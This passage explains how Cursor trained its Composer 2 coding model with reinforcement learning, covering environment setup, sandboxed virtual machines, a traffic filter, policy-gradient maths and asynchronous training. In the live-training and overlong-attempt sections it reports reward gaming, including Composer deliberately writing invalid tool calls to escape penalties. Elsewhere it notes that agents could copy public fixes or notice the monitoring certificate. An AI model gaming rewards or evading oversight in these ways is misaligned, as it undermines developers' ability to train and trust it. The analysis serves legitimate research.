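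*Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall* (Jain, Warner and Zhai) describes how Cursor used Composer 1.5 to set up the environments in which it trained Composer 2. If an environment is set up incorrectly, the model works on repairing it instead of solving the task. In the worst case, no attempt can succeed, and the computation produces no useful training signal.

Autoinstall divides the job between two agents. The first explores the codebase and proposes ten commands that should work in a properly configured project, with a rough description of the output each should produce. Typical commands install the project, run its tests or launch the program. The second agent receives the unconfigured codebase and three of the ten commands, and tries to get them working. Cursor then runs all three and compares their output with the descriptions. If any output doesn't match, the second stage starts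 again. After five failures, Cursor discards the environment.

When something is missing, the agent often makes a substitute, such as a placeholder image, a fake database table or a stand-in for cloud storage. Jain and colleagues tried the system on Celo, a large blockchain project with sparse documentation in its repository. The first agent looked up more setup commands on the project's website. The second had to install a related project, Foundry, and start a small application. Its first try at starting the application failed, but on the next it found that it could create a mock user and run the application locally.

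Because a separate agent proposes the commands, the installing agent can't choose easy ones for itself. But three working commands don't prove that the whole project works, and a test may pass with a fake database table that doesn't behave like the real one.

The limit of five tries also affects which projects end up in the training set. If each try at an ordinary web project independently had a 60 per cent chance of success, Cursor would keep 99 per cent of such projects. If the chance were 5 per cent, it would keep only 23 per cent. The projects that are hardest to install will therefore be scarce in training, and these may include the large commercial systems that many professional programmers work on. Jain and colleagues don't report how many environments Cursor discarded. They expect Composer 2 to be better at setting up environments for its successors, since it scored 61.7 per cent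 on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark that includes setup tasks, against 47.9 per cent for Composer 1.5.

### From a request to a running machine

The technical report describes how an attempt gets its machine:

1. The trainer, the software that updates the model's weights, sends a request to a global service.
2. That service passes the request to one of several clusters of Anyrun, Cursor's platform for running code it doesn't trust.
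3. The cluster's management software finds a server with room and starts a virtual machine there, using Firecracker, a program for running small virtual machines.
4. The machine provides a full development environment, including a browser and a graphical desktop. It starts with a library of tools that the harness can call from outside.

Cursor built Anyrun both for training and to run Cloud Agents, a product that lets customers start an agent on a remote machine from a phone or a chat program. In *Building Cursor Composer*, Robinson (2025) explained that Cursor was developing Cloud Agents at the same time as its first RL system, and that the same virtual machines suited both.

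Many smaller projects use containers instead. A container has its own files but shares the core of the server's operating system with other containers, whereas a virtual machine behaves like a whole computer. Cassano said that normal containers don't work very well for imitating a developer's machine. For example, the agent needs a running database to test a change to it, and some of the projects that autoinstall prepares start their own containers. A virtual machine also isolates untrusted code from the rest of the server more strongly.

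Each Anyrun cluster can start more than 500 machines per second and manage hundreds of thousands. That is faster than most companies' clusters can start containers, according to Machine Learning at Scale's *Cursor Composer 2 report deep dive*. Training needs this speed because it requests machines in bursts. Cassano described asking for 100,000 machines at once, which a single cluster would take about 200 seconds to start at that rate. With 16 attempts per task, that many machines can handle 6,250 tasks at a time. Cursor hasn't said how many machines the Composer 2 run used, only that they were in four regions.

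A virtual machine may need far more computing power while it starts than later. Reserving enough for every machine's peak would leave much of Cursor's hardware idle. Planning for average use would risk overloading a server during a burst of activity. Cursor therefore measures the actual load on each server's processors, memory and disks before placing another virtual machine on it.

### Copying a machine in the middle of its work

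Anyrun can save a snapshot of a machine, including its memory and files. It can also fork a machine, which creates a second copy. Anyrun first tries to put the copy on the same server, and moves it elsewhere if there isn't room.

Copying the files alone would often not be enough, because part of the machine's state exists only in memory. By its 150th action, for example, an agent may have started a web server and left a debugger paused halfway through a function. Without a snapshot, returning to that point would mean repeating all 150 actions, which takes time and might not give the same result. Snapshots let Cursor recover unfinished attempts after a fault. They can also preserve the machine as it was at the end of an attempt, so a researcher can check whether the agent cheated if the reward looks suspiciously high.

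Forks could also help separate good actions from bad ones, which a single final reward doesn't do. Cursor could let the model continue several times from the same midpoint and see which continuations succeed, but it hasn't said that it does this.

### Running the real product behind the training

Some tools depend on software outside the virtual machine. For example, semantic search, which finds code by meaning, needs an index of the codebase. Cursor therefore keeps a separate copy of the product's server software, called a shadow deployment, and uses it both to prepare the training data and to run the attempts. The model gets the product's real search results, and a fault in an experiment is less likely to affect customers.

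Robinson cited semantic search as an example of the benefit. Cursor found that the tool helped nearly every model in its harness, but especially Composer, which had trained with it and become a "power user". Robinson gave no figures. A model that has always had semantic search may also be worse at working without it, which would also make the tool look especially helpful.

Machine Learning at Scale credits the matching harness with a big part of Composer 2's 25-point lead over Kimi K2.5 on CursorBench. That is plausible, but Cursor has published no comparison with a model trained the same way in a simpler harness. Continued pretraining and RL on any good set of coding tasks would also have produced some of the gain.

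Cursor deliberately makes some training tools differ from those in the product. It sometimes checks a tool's inputs more strictly during training to teach the model to be precise. For example, if the product accepted a file path with a stray space at the end but the training version rejected it, the model would learn to leave the space out. This mismatch is fairly safe, because an input that passes the strict check will also pass the lenient one. Cursor also removes certain tools from some environments to make the model easier to steer. Presumably a model that has practised with different sets of tools relies less on any one of them.

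### What a mismatch can teach a model

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a mismatch that did cause trouble. It occurred in a different kind of training, in which Cursor updates Composer using its sessions with live users. At first, Cursor discarded any example in which the model had written an invalid tool call, so a call that failed for the user didn't count against the model in training. Composer learned to write invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail.

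A simplified calculation shows why. Let a success be worth 1, a failure −1 and a discarded example 0. If the model has a probability $p$ of solving the task, the average value of an honest attempt is

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot(-1) = 2p - 1$$

This is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so on those tasks a broken call is worth more than a real attempt. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. This makes a broken call worth −1 in the calculation, so a real attempt is never worth less.

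Simulated training also lacks a real user, and Jackson and colleagues write that models built to imitate users introduce their own errors. Training on live sessions avoids these errors and gives some idea of what simulated training missed. Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 by comparing versions on real users. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and response times fell by 10.3 per cent. The first two gains are small, but user feedback is noisy, so larger gains may have been possible than this test found.

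### Filtering the internet

Agents often need the internet to install a package or read documentation. During training, all of a machine's internet traffic goes through Anygress, a service within Anyrun. Anygress checks requests against detailed rules and removes sensitive headers, the parts of a web request that can carry data such as access keys.

Cursor routes traffic through Anygress by redirecting network connections, so programs need no special settings. The usual method is to set variables on the machine that tell programs where to send their requests, but some programs ignore these variables, and a model that lists them could notice that its machine is unusual. Because most web traffic is encrypted, Cursor also installs its own root certificate, which makes the machine trust Anygress to stand in for other websites. Anygress can then decrypt a request, inspect it and send it on. A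 model could still detect this setup if it looked for the extra certificate.

Cursor says the aim is to limit any effect on the outside world. This matters more during training than in a finished product, because the agent is still trying out behaviour that Cursor hasn't checked, and no programmer is watching. If 100,000 agents each retried a failed download every second, they could knock a small website offline. An agent might also find a working password in a repository and use it to change somebody's data.

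The filter could also prevent one form of cheating. If a task comes from a public project, the developers' fix is often public too, so an agent with web access could find and copy it. Cursor hasn't published Anygress's rules, so it isn't clear whether they block this.

### How open projects produce tasks

Much recent published research is on using language models to create tasks. These papers describe the part of the process that Cursor has not disclosed.

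*FrogNano* shows how the right mix of tasks can change during training. In the first round, 85.2 per cent of the tasks were bug fixes. When an initial attempt at the fifth round brought weaker gains, the researchers switched to a stronger model for writing tasks and aimed for tasks that the agent solved no more than half the time. Bug fixes fell to 40.7 per cent of the tasks, while 24.0 per cent involved adding features, 17.0 per cent reorganising code and 12.4 per cent making code faster. Because the researchers changed the task-writing model and the target difficulty together, the results don't show how much the greater variety helped. Still, they fit Cursor's decision to train on more than the isolated bug fixes that dominate SWE-bench.

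Another way to get harder tasks is to rewrite existing ones repeatedly, as *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) does for command-line work. Reviewers' ratings of the tasks' usefulness for training rose from 4.514 after one round of rewriting to 4.761 after fifteen. This rating gives 60 per cent of the weight to a task's value and 40 per cent to its readiness for release. The published figures imply that value rose while readiness fell from about 4.80 to 4.63. The comparison also uses the 40 best tasks from the first round but only the ten best from the fifteenth, which may make the later round look better. Ratings are also weaker evidence than the performance of a model trained on the tasks.

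*SKT* (2026) starts from published skills, which are packages of instructions for agents. It builds 4,000 tasks from 2,000 skills and pairs each task with four teacher models and two harnesses, for 32,000 possible demonstrations. Using more than one harness makes sense if other people will run the finished model in software they choose, but Cursor trained Composer 2 for a single product.

### Where Cursor's tasks came from

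Cursor hasn't disclosed how many tasks it used or where the prompts came from. Cassano's remarks suggest that many of the codebases came from GitHub, but a repository doesn't come with realistic user requests. Cursor could have had a model write the requests, or based them on past changes to the code. It could also have used recorded sessions from its editor, which would match real use best but raise the same concern about customers' code as the pretraining data.

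The company has disclosed even less about how it checks solutions. The technical report says only that the reward depends on the code's correctness, succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles. When Huang asked about the reward signal, Cassano declined to discuss it. So outsiders can't estimate how often a faulty solution, such as the repair that broke the shop's invoices, passed Cursor's checks and earned a reward.

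## Updating the model from its own attempts

After scoring a set of attempts, Cursor's software uses the scores to update about a trillion weights. It does this with a policy gradient method, a type of technique that dates to the early 1990s. The basic rule is short, and most of Cursor's decisions concern steps that other developers have added to it.

### From scores to weights

Each update applies the same four steps to many tasks at once:

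1. The model makes $G$ separate attempts at one task. Cursor keeps $G$ fixed but hasn't disclosed it.
2. The scorer gives the attempts rewards $R_1, \ldots, R_G$.
3. The trainer subtracts the group's average reward from each reward. The result is the attempt's advantage, $A_i = R_i - \bar{R}$.
4. The trainer adjusts the weights. Tokens that the model wrote in an attempt with a positive advantage become more probable, and those in an attempt with a negative advantage become less probable.

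Suppose the model makes four attempts at the shop's export bug. Two of them change the comparison in the export, pass all the tests and get a reward of 1. The other two change the shared function, break the invoices and get 0. The average reward is 0.5, so the advantage is 0.5 for each of the first two attempts and −0.5 for each of the other two.

Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, even if it belongs to a pointless file read in a successful attempt. But if all four attempts began by searching for the export code, the two successes raise the probability of that search about as much as the two failures lower it. The edits differ between successes and failures, so the changes to their probabilities don't cancel. Over many groups, the probabilities of actions that affect the outcome change most.

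The rule follows from the goal of maximizing the average reward. Let $P_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces the rollout $\tau$. The gradient of the average reward is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)$$

because the gradient of a logarithm, $\nabla \log P$, equals $\nabla P / P$. The right-hand side is an average over rollouts, so the trainer can estimate it from a sample. It also never has to differentiate the reward, which would be impossible with a test suite.

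The probability of a rollout is a product of the probabilities of the model's actions and of the tools' responses. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The responses don't depend on the weights, so they drop out:

$$\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid x, a_1, y_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, y_{t-1})$$

Subtracting a constant from every reward doesn't change the gradient on average. The probabilities of all rollouts add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and so is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau)$. But the subtraction removes a lot of noise from the gradient estimate. Without it, two attempts with rewards of 0.9 and 1 would both become more probable, and the model would learn which was better only from the small difference between two large increases.

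The group average includes the attempt's own reward, so it isn't quite a constant. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, point out that this only rescales the update. Comparing an attempt's reward with the average of the others would multiply the advantage by $G/(G-1)$, or 16/15 for a group of 16.

PPO, an older and widely used method, trains a second model to predict the reward from each point in an attempt. These predictions could help separate good actions from bad ones within the attempt, but training the second model takes a lot of compute, while the group average can be calculated from the attempts' rewards alone.

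### Full updates, fresh prompts and unfinished attempts

Cursor updates all of the model's weights, whereas some developers save memory by training only a small set of added weights. It uses the Adam optimizer, which, unlike AdamW, doesn't pull the weights towards zero. Adam evens out the size of the steps, so multiplying all the advantages by the same number makes little difference, but multiplying them by different numbers for different attempts or tasks changes what the model learns.

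Because Cursor uses each prompt only once, the model can't raise its reward by memorising the answer to a task it has already seen.

Some attempts reach the maximum length before the model has finished, and a scorer will often fail them even if the work was going well. Yu and colleagues, who developed the DAPO method, proposed masking these attempts, or leaving them out of the update. Masking avoids some unfair penalties, but it also removes the penalty for rambling, so the model can learn to run past the limit on hard tasks instead of failing them. Composer learned to avoid penalties in a similar way when Cursor discarded broken tool calls from its live training.

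The *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites a study by Du and colleagues in which masking overlong attempts made outputs grow too quickly. Cursor saw no benefit from masking in small tests, so it kept these attempts, which are uncommon because the model can summarise its work and continue. The report also cites Liu and colleagues as finding that masking helps on short and medium reasoning tasks but does little for the longest ones. The main text of their paper contains no such test, so Cursor probably meant a different paper.

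### Two divisions that Cursor left out

Cursor's method is close to GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024. GRPO also compares attempts within a group, but it gives every token in attempt $i$ the weight

$$\frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma\,|o_i|}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens that the model wrote in the attempt. Cursor removed both divisions and kept only $R_i - \bar{R}$. It was following Liu and colleagues, who call this version Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". GRPO also limits how far one update can move a token's probability, but Cursor's report doesn't mention such a limit.

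Dividing by the length of each attempt teaches the model to prefer long failures to short ones. If two failed attempts both have an advantage of −0.5, but one took 2,000 tokens and the other 20,000, each token of the longer attempt gets only a tenth of the penalty that each token of the shorter one gets. Among successes, the same division favours short ones. A coding agent trained this way might work longer and longer on a bug it can't fix, which would waste the user's time and money.

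Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics problems with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even when the reward was improving more slowly. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test problems much shorter, without reducing accuracy. Liu and colleagues also found the division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't include it. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

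*RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same bias and traces much of it to wrong answers. In its tests of a simpler training method, learning from both right and wrong answers led to longer outputs than learning from right answers alone.

Some of the growth in response length during RL may have come from this division, though researchers had often taken longer responses as a sign that the model was learning to reason. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of RL for mathematics on about ten open models, notes that responses can also grow longer because a model in an unstable run may repeat itself until it reaches the length limit.

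**Standard deviation.** The other division can make a trivial difference count as much as a complete failure. Take two groups of four attempts:

| Rewards | Average | Minus the average | Also divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0.98 | 0.995 | 0.005, 0.005, 0.005, −0.015 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, −0.75 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

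In the upper group, all four attempts might have fixed the bug, with one losing 0.02 for a clumsy comment. In the lower group, one attempt failed outright. The division gives the clumsy comment and the failure the same weight, whereas without it the failure would have 50 times as much weight.

Cursor is especially vulnerable to this problem because it adds small rewards and penalties for style, communication and length to the reward for correct code. As the model improves, more groups consist entirely of correct solutions, whose rewards differ only in these small terms. Under GRPO, a growing share of the training would then go toward style.

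Liu and colleagues object to the division for a related reason. When rewards are only 0 or 1, the standard deviation is largest for tasks the model solves half the time, so dividing by it gives relatively more weight to very easy and very hard tasks. If one attempt in 16 succeeds, the standard deviation is 0.24, compared with 0.5 when eight succeed, so the division roughly doubles the weight of the harder task relative to the other. A developer might well want that for hard tasks, but the formula gives the same boost to tasks the model almost always solves.

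### A penalty for moving too far

Cursor also penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference model:

$$\text{maximize}\quad \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reference is usually the model before RL. Cursor does not disclose its reference or its value of $\beta$.

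The penalty limits the damage from a flawed reward, since exploiting a loophole often requires actions the reference model would rarely take. It can also help preserve abilities that the RL tasks don't exercise.

Liu and colleagues leave the penalty out because they score answers with a fixed rule. A learned reward model may be accurate only for text similar to its training data, but a fixed rule doesn't have that weakness. Leaving the penalty out also saves the compute needed to run the reference model. Cursor has more reason to keep the penalty, because style and communication are harder to score with a fixed rule than whether a number is correct.

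Computing the KL divergence exactly would require a sum over every text that the model could write. The trainer estimates it from text that the model did write. For a sampled token $x$, let $q(x)$ be the probability under the current model, $p(x)$ the probability under the reference, and $r = p(x)/q(x)$. Two common estimators are

$$k_1 = -\log r \qquad\qquad k_3 = (r-1) - \log r$$

The KL divergence is by definition the average of $-\log r$ over samples from $q$, so $k_1$ is right on average. $k_3$ is also right on average, because its extra term $r - 1$ averages to zero: the average of $r$ is $\sum q \cdot p/q = \sum p = 1$. When the two models assign similar probabilities, $\log r$ is close to $r - 1$, so the extra term cancels most of the noise. Many open-source RL programs use $k_3$ for this reason.

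Cursor chose $k_1$ because $k_3$ becomes extremely noisy when the two distributions are far apart. Two bell curves show how quickly this happens. Let $q$ be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $p$ be the same curve shifted by a distance $d$. Dividing one density by the other gives

$$\log r = dx - \frac{d^2}{2}$$

So $k_1 = d^2/2 - dx$. Its average is $d^2/2$, the true KL divergence, and its variance is $d^2$. The variance of $k_3$ is the variance of $r - \log r$:

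$$\mathrm{Var}(k_3) = \underbrace{(e^{d^2}-1)}_{\mathrm{Var}(r)} + \underbrace{d^2}_{\mathrm{Var}(\log r)} - \;2\underbrace{d^2}_{\mathrm{Cov}(r,\,\log r)} = e^{d^2} - 1 - d^2$$

Weighting by $r$ turns an average over $q$ into an average over $p$, which moves the mean of $\log r$ from $-d^2/2$ to $d^2/2$. The covariance is the difference between these two means, $d^2$.

| Distance $d$ | True KL | Variance of $k_1$ | Variance of $k_3$ |
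|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.034 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 49.6 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 8,093 |

Up to a distance of about 1.12, $k_3$ is the less noisy estimator. Beyond that, its variance explodes.

The same thing can happen with tokens. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the current model gives it 0.001, then $r$ is 500. In the rare cases when the model writes that token, $k_1$ is −6.2 and $k_3$ is about 493, which is large enough to outweigh the estimates from many ordinary tokens. If the two models agree closely on most tokens, $k_1$ is noisier than $k_3$ on those tokens, so by choosing $k_1$ Cursor accepted some extra noise there to avoid rare huge values. Its report supports the choice with a chart of two bell curves, but doesn't show how far Composer 2 moved from its reference.

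### Where the penalty enters

The trainer can subtract the estimated KL penalty from each attempt's reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it directly. The reference model doesn't change, so the gradient of $k_1 = \log q - \log p$ is $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. This averages to zero, for the same reason that subtracting a constant from the rewards has no effect on average, so differentiating $k_1$ directly would add noise without pulling the model back towards the reference. If the trainer subtracts the penalty from the reward instead, $k_1$ multiplies this gradient, and the average is the true gradient of the KL divergence.

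Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared the options by training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems:

| Estimator and place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Biased | Collapsed partly or completely |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Biased | Stable |

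$k_3$ is stable in the loss because its gradient for each token is that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference to the model. This penalty differs from the intended one, but it still pulls the model towards the reference.

Of the two stable options, using $k_1$ in the reward gave better models. With $\beta$ at 0.05, its relative advantage for Qwen2.5-7B was about 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on science questions outside the training subject. For the Llama model, the advantage was about 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on science.

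Shah and colleagues also tested a setup closer to Cursor's, using Dr. GRPO on attempts from versions of the model that were 5, 10 or 20 updates old. None of the four options has a correct gradient on such off-policy data, but the same two remained stable and also stabilised runs that were unstable without any penalty. These tests used a 4-billion-parameter model on a number puzzle, a much smaller model and a very different task from Cursor's trillion-parameter model and coding work.

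Another solution is to differentiate $k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2$. Its value is a biased estimate of the KL divergence, but its gradient is correct on average when the data come from the current model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a trick in the open-source RL program verl, which reports the value of $k_3$ but uses the gradient of $k_2$. On off-policy data, the gradient of $k_2$ is also biased, though generally less than those of $k_1$ and $k_3$ in the loss. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found $k_2$ the most stable of the three in the loss for diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right. In those models, drift was unrestrained with $k_1$, and $k_3$ caused sudden spikes in the gradient.

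Recent work therefore supports Cursor's choice of $k_1$ if Cursor put it in the reward. The technical report doesn't specify this, but Cursor probably did. Its argument for $k_1$ is about noise in the estimated value, and with $k_1$ that value affects the update only through the reward. A team that put the report's formula in its loss instead would have no working penalty.

### New solutions or better odds

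The update can only reinforce what the model has already tried, which is partly why researchers disagree about whether RL teaches new solutions. The usual test counts a problem as solved if at least one of many attempts succeeds. Cursor calls this measure best-of-K, though most researchers know it as pass@k.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. In another run, RL raised the one-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5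 per cent but lowered the score at 256 attempts.

An invented example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Before RL, a model solves problem A 20 per cent of the time and problem B 2 per cent of the time. After RL, it solves A 90 per cent of the time and never solves B.

| Attempts per problem | Solved before RL | Solved after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 8 | 49% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 50% |

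RL can fail to reinforce a good solution that the model rarely tries. If a model picks the better of two approaches with probability $p$, the average update towards that approach is proportional to $p(1-p)$. At $p = 0.001$, the update is about 250 times weaker than at $p = 0.5$, and the model may never sample the better approach.

Yue and colleagues also argue that the original models could already produce the RL-trained models' solutions. On AIME24, a mathematics competition, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that the RL-trained model could. It also gave a high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, but that analysis used only two problems. The evidence on code, which is more relevant to Cursor, shows the same pattern as in mathematics. It comes from models with 7 and 14 billion parameters solving short, self-contained programming problems.

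The choice of algorithm made little difference. Yue and colleagues measured the gap between the RL-trained model's score with one attempt and the original model's score with 256. Across six algorithms, the gap ranged from 42.6 to 43.9 points, with GRPO's the largest. Cursor's changes to GRPO are therefore more likely to affect length and stability than to settle this dispute.

A month earlier, *SimpleRL-Zoo* had concluded that RL does more than rerank answers the model already gives. One 7-billion-parameter model's score had more than tripled after 80 rounds of RL. But Yue and colleagues tested several of the models this project had released and found that the original models, before RL, overtook them when given enough attempts.

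*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains at both 1 and 256 attempts for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method finds problems at or beyond the edge of what a model can solve, provides guidance from a teacher, and then uses RL to consolidate what the model has learned. This shows that training that includes RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve. The result is compatible with Yue and colleagues' findings on RL alone, since they also found that a model can learn new solutions from a stronger teacher.

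Continued pretraining is another way to teach a model what it can't easily discover through RL. Liu and colleagues applied RL to Llama-3.2-3B, a small model that was weak at mathematics, and it improved only slightly. After continued pretraining on mathematical text, the same kind of RL improved it much more.

### Cursor's best-of-K result

Cursor measured both kinds of score throughout the RL run, and both rose. The technical report concludes that, in Cursor's setting, RL improved the model's coverage of correct solutions rather than only reweighting a fixed set of them. Rush writes in the shorter summary that the result suggests the model is "learning new solution paths".

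The result counts against the possibility that RL made the model so repetitive that extra attempts became useless. Cursor tested the model on held-out tasks and CursorBench, so it can't have raised its scores by memorising answers to its training prompts.

But best-of-K can rise without any new solutions. If RL raises the success rate on a task from 1 to 20 per cent, the chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts goes from 8 to 83 per cent. The model could already solve that task and only became more reliable. Yue and colleagues saw the same improvement at small numbers of attempts. The disagreement is about large numbers of attempts, and the text of Cursor's report doesn't give K or describe a comparison with the starting model at hundreds of attempts.

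Some of the rise in best-of-K may also come from the model learning to use Cursor's tools. A model that often writes invalid tool calls can fail all K attempts at a bug it knows how to fix. Once RL corrects the calls, best-of-K rises even though the model has learned nothing new about programming.

There are still good reasons to think RL might achieve more in Cursor's setting. Yue and colleagues suggest that training with many rounds of interaction could overcome the limits they found, because an agent receives new information from its environment. For example, a failing test can lead a model to a repair it would rarely have written from the bug report alone. Cursor also trained a far larger model than any in their study.

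On long tasks, it is also harder to distinguish learning new solutions from becoming more likely to produce existing ones. Suppose a task takes 200 actions, and one mistake ruins it. If the model gets each action right 90 per cent of the time, its chance of finishing is less than one in a billion. At 99 per cent, the chance is 13 per cent. RL could produce this improvement without teaching the model any new action, yet the model could now sometimes finish a task that it could never have finished in practice. Real agents can recover from many mistakes, so the effect is smaller, but it makes a rise in best-of-K more plausible for coding agents than for models answering a mathematics question in one go.

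Cursor could test its conclusion by running the checkpoint from just before RL and the final model on the same tasks, with several hundred attempts per task. With 100 tasks and 256 attempts per task, the two models would need 51,200 rollouts, about half the number of machines that Cassano described requesting at once. If the final model still solved more tasks, even after Cursor corrected the earlier checkpoint's tool-call errors, that would be much stronger evidence that RL had extended what the model can do.

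## Keeping the training run stable across data centres

The update rule assumes that the current model generated the rollouts it learns from. This was never quite true in the Composer 2 run, because many rollouts took so long that the weights changed before they finished, and the machines that generated the rollouts did slightly different arithmetic from the machines that computed the updates. Either difference can make training collapse, so Cursor put a lot of engineering into keeping both small.

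### Generating and training at the same time

In the simplest RL schedule, the model makes a batch of attempts with fixed weights, and then the trainer uses the finished batch to update them. Dzhulgakov told Sequoia Capital that an attempt might run for five to ten minutes, or longer on harder tasks. If generating attempts and training each have their own GPUs (the chips that run the model), about half of the capacity is idle at any time.

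Using the same GPUs for both jobs avoids that, but the GPUs still generate text inefficiently, as Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues explain in *PipelineRL* (2025). A GPU is efficient only when it works on many sequences at once. On one Nvidia H100, a 7-billion-parameter model's output rose almost in proportion to the number of sequences, up to 128. As the short attempts finish, fewer sequences remain, until a GPU may be generating only a handful of long ones. Coding sessions vary especially widely in length, since one task may take three tool calls and another three hundred.

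Developers can make fuller use of the GPUs by generating enough attempts for several updates at once, but the later updates learn from attempts made by an outdated version of the model. In Piché and colleagues' tests on mathematics problems, training still worked when each batch of attempts covered 32 updates but diverged at 64.

Cursor used asynchronous RL, in which training and rollout generation both run all the time. The trainer takes finished rollouts as they arrive, and the other machines keep starting new ones with the latest weights they have. By the time a rollout reaches the trainer, the weights have usually changed, so the data are off-policy. Dzhulgakov guessed that this makes learning a few per cent less effective, a much smaller loss than leaving half the GPUs idle.

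The harm comes from counting rollouts in the wrong proportions. The policy gradient is an average in which each rollout should appear as often as the current model, $\pi$, would produce it. If an older model, $\mu$, wrote the rollouts, those that $\mu$ favoured appear too often. In theory, the trainer can correct this by multiplying each rollout's contribution by a ratio, a technique called importance sampling:

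$$w = \prod_{t} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid \text{everything before})}{\mu(a_t \mid \text{everything before})}$$

On long rollouts, the product can become very large. If $\pi$ gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1 per cent higher than $\mu$ did, the ratio is $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000, and that one rollout dominates the update. Developers therefore usually correct each token separately and cap its ratio, which leaves some bias. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* mentions no such correction. It describes Cursor's main strategy as keeping the samples from becoming very off-policy.

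### Changing the weights in the middle of a rollout

Suppose a rollout takes 40 minutes and the trainer finishes an update every 10. If the rollout uses its starting weights throughout, all of its tokens are four updates old when it ends. Cursor used a method similar to PipelineRL to reduce this lag. When new weights arrive, the inference engine, which runs the model to generate text, pauses briefly, loads them and continues the unfinished rollouts. In this example, the tokens would then range from four updates old in the first quarter of the rollout to one in the last, with an average of 2.5.

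Piché and colleagues tested this approach on 128 H100s with a 7-billion-parameter model. The approach reached the same reward about twice as fast as an alternating schedule with 32 updates per batch. Its oldest tokens were staler than any in the alternating runs, but by a standard measure its data as a whole stayed about as close to the current model as data from an alternating schedule with 8 updates per batch. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that streaming data and weights in this way raised both a run's speed and the performance it could eventually reach.

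To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, the engine stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache. When the weights change mid-rollout, the cache still contains results computed with the old weights. Piché and colleagues found that the output differed only slightly more from the current model's when they kept the old cache than when they recomputed it. But their test used sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, and Composer 2's context window is about a hundred times as long. Cursor hasn't said whether it kept the cache.

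### Four services in several regions

Cursor built the system as four separate services, for training, environments, inference and evaluations. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the run used GPUs in three regions and CPUs in four. The CPUs are the ordinary processors that ran the Anyrun machines. During the run, the evaluation service tested checkpoints on a fixed copy of the product, using GPUs temporarily for each test.

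Training has to stay in one place because its GPUs constantly exchange data and work in lockstep, but rollouts can be generated in several places because each copy of the model can work alone. Cassano said on Sequoia Capital's podcast that large single clusters are hard to find, so Cursor trained in one cluster and spread inference over smaller ones in the US and Europe. When few customers were using Composer 1.5, Cursor also used some of the GPUs that served it for the training run. This may be why Cassano counted four clusters in the podcast but "3 (sometimes 4)" in a post quoted in Fireworks AI's *frontier rl is cheaper than you think*.

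Fireworks AI ran the inference. Cassano said Cursor could have built its own engine but preferred its engineers to work on improving the training. A good engine also reduces the number of GPUs needed. Training on a token takes about as much computation as three forward passes, one to compute the probabilities and two for the gradients, while generating a token takes one. Cassano concluded that inference should ideally need only a third as many GPUs as training. Dzhulgakov said the conventional split instead gives two-thirds of the cluster to inference. Cassano attributed the difference to unoptimised open-source engines; Fireworks sells an optimised one. Neither gave Cursor's actual split.

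### Sending only the weights that changed

Each training step took 5 to 15 minutes and produced a new version of the model, about a terabyte in size. Sending a full version over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection would take about 13 minutes, so the inference clusters would receive each version roughly when the next one was ready.

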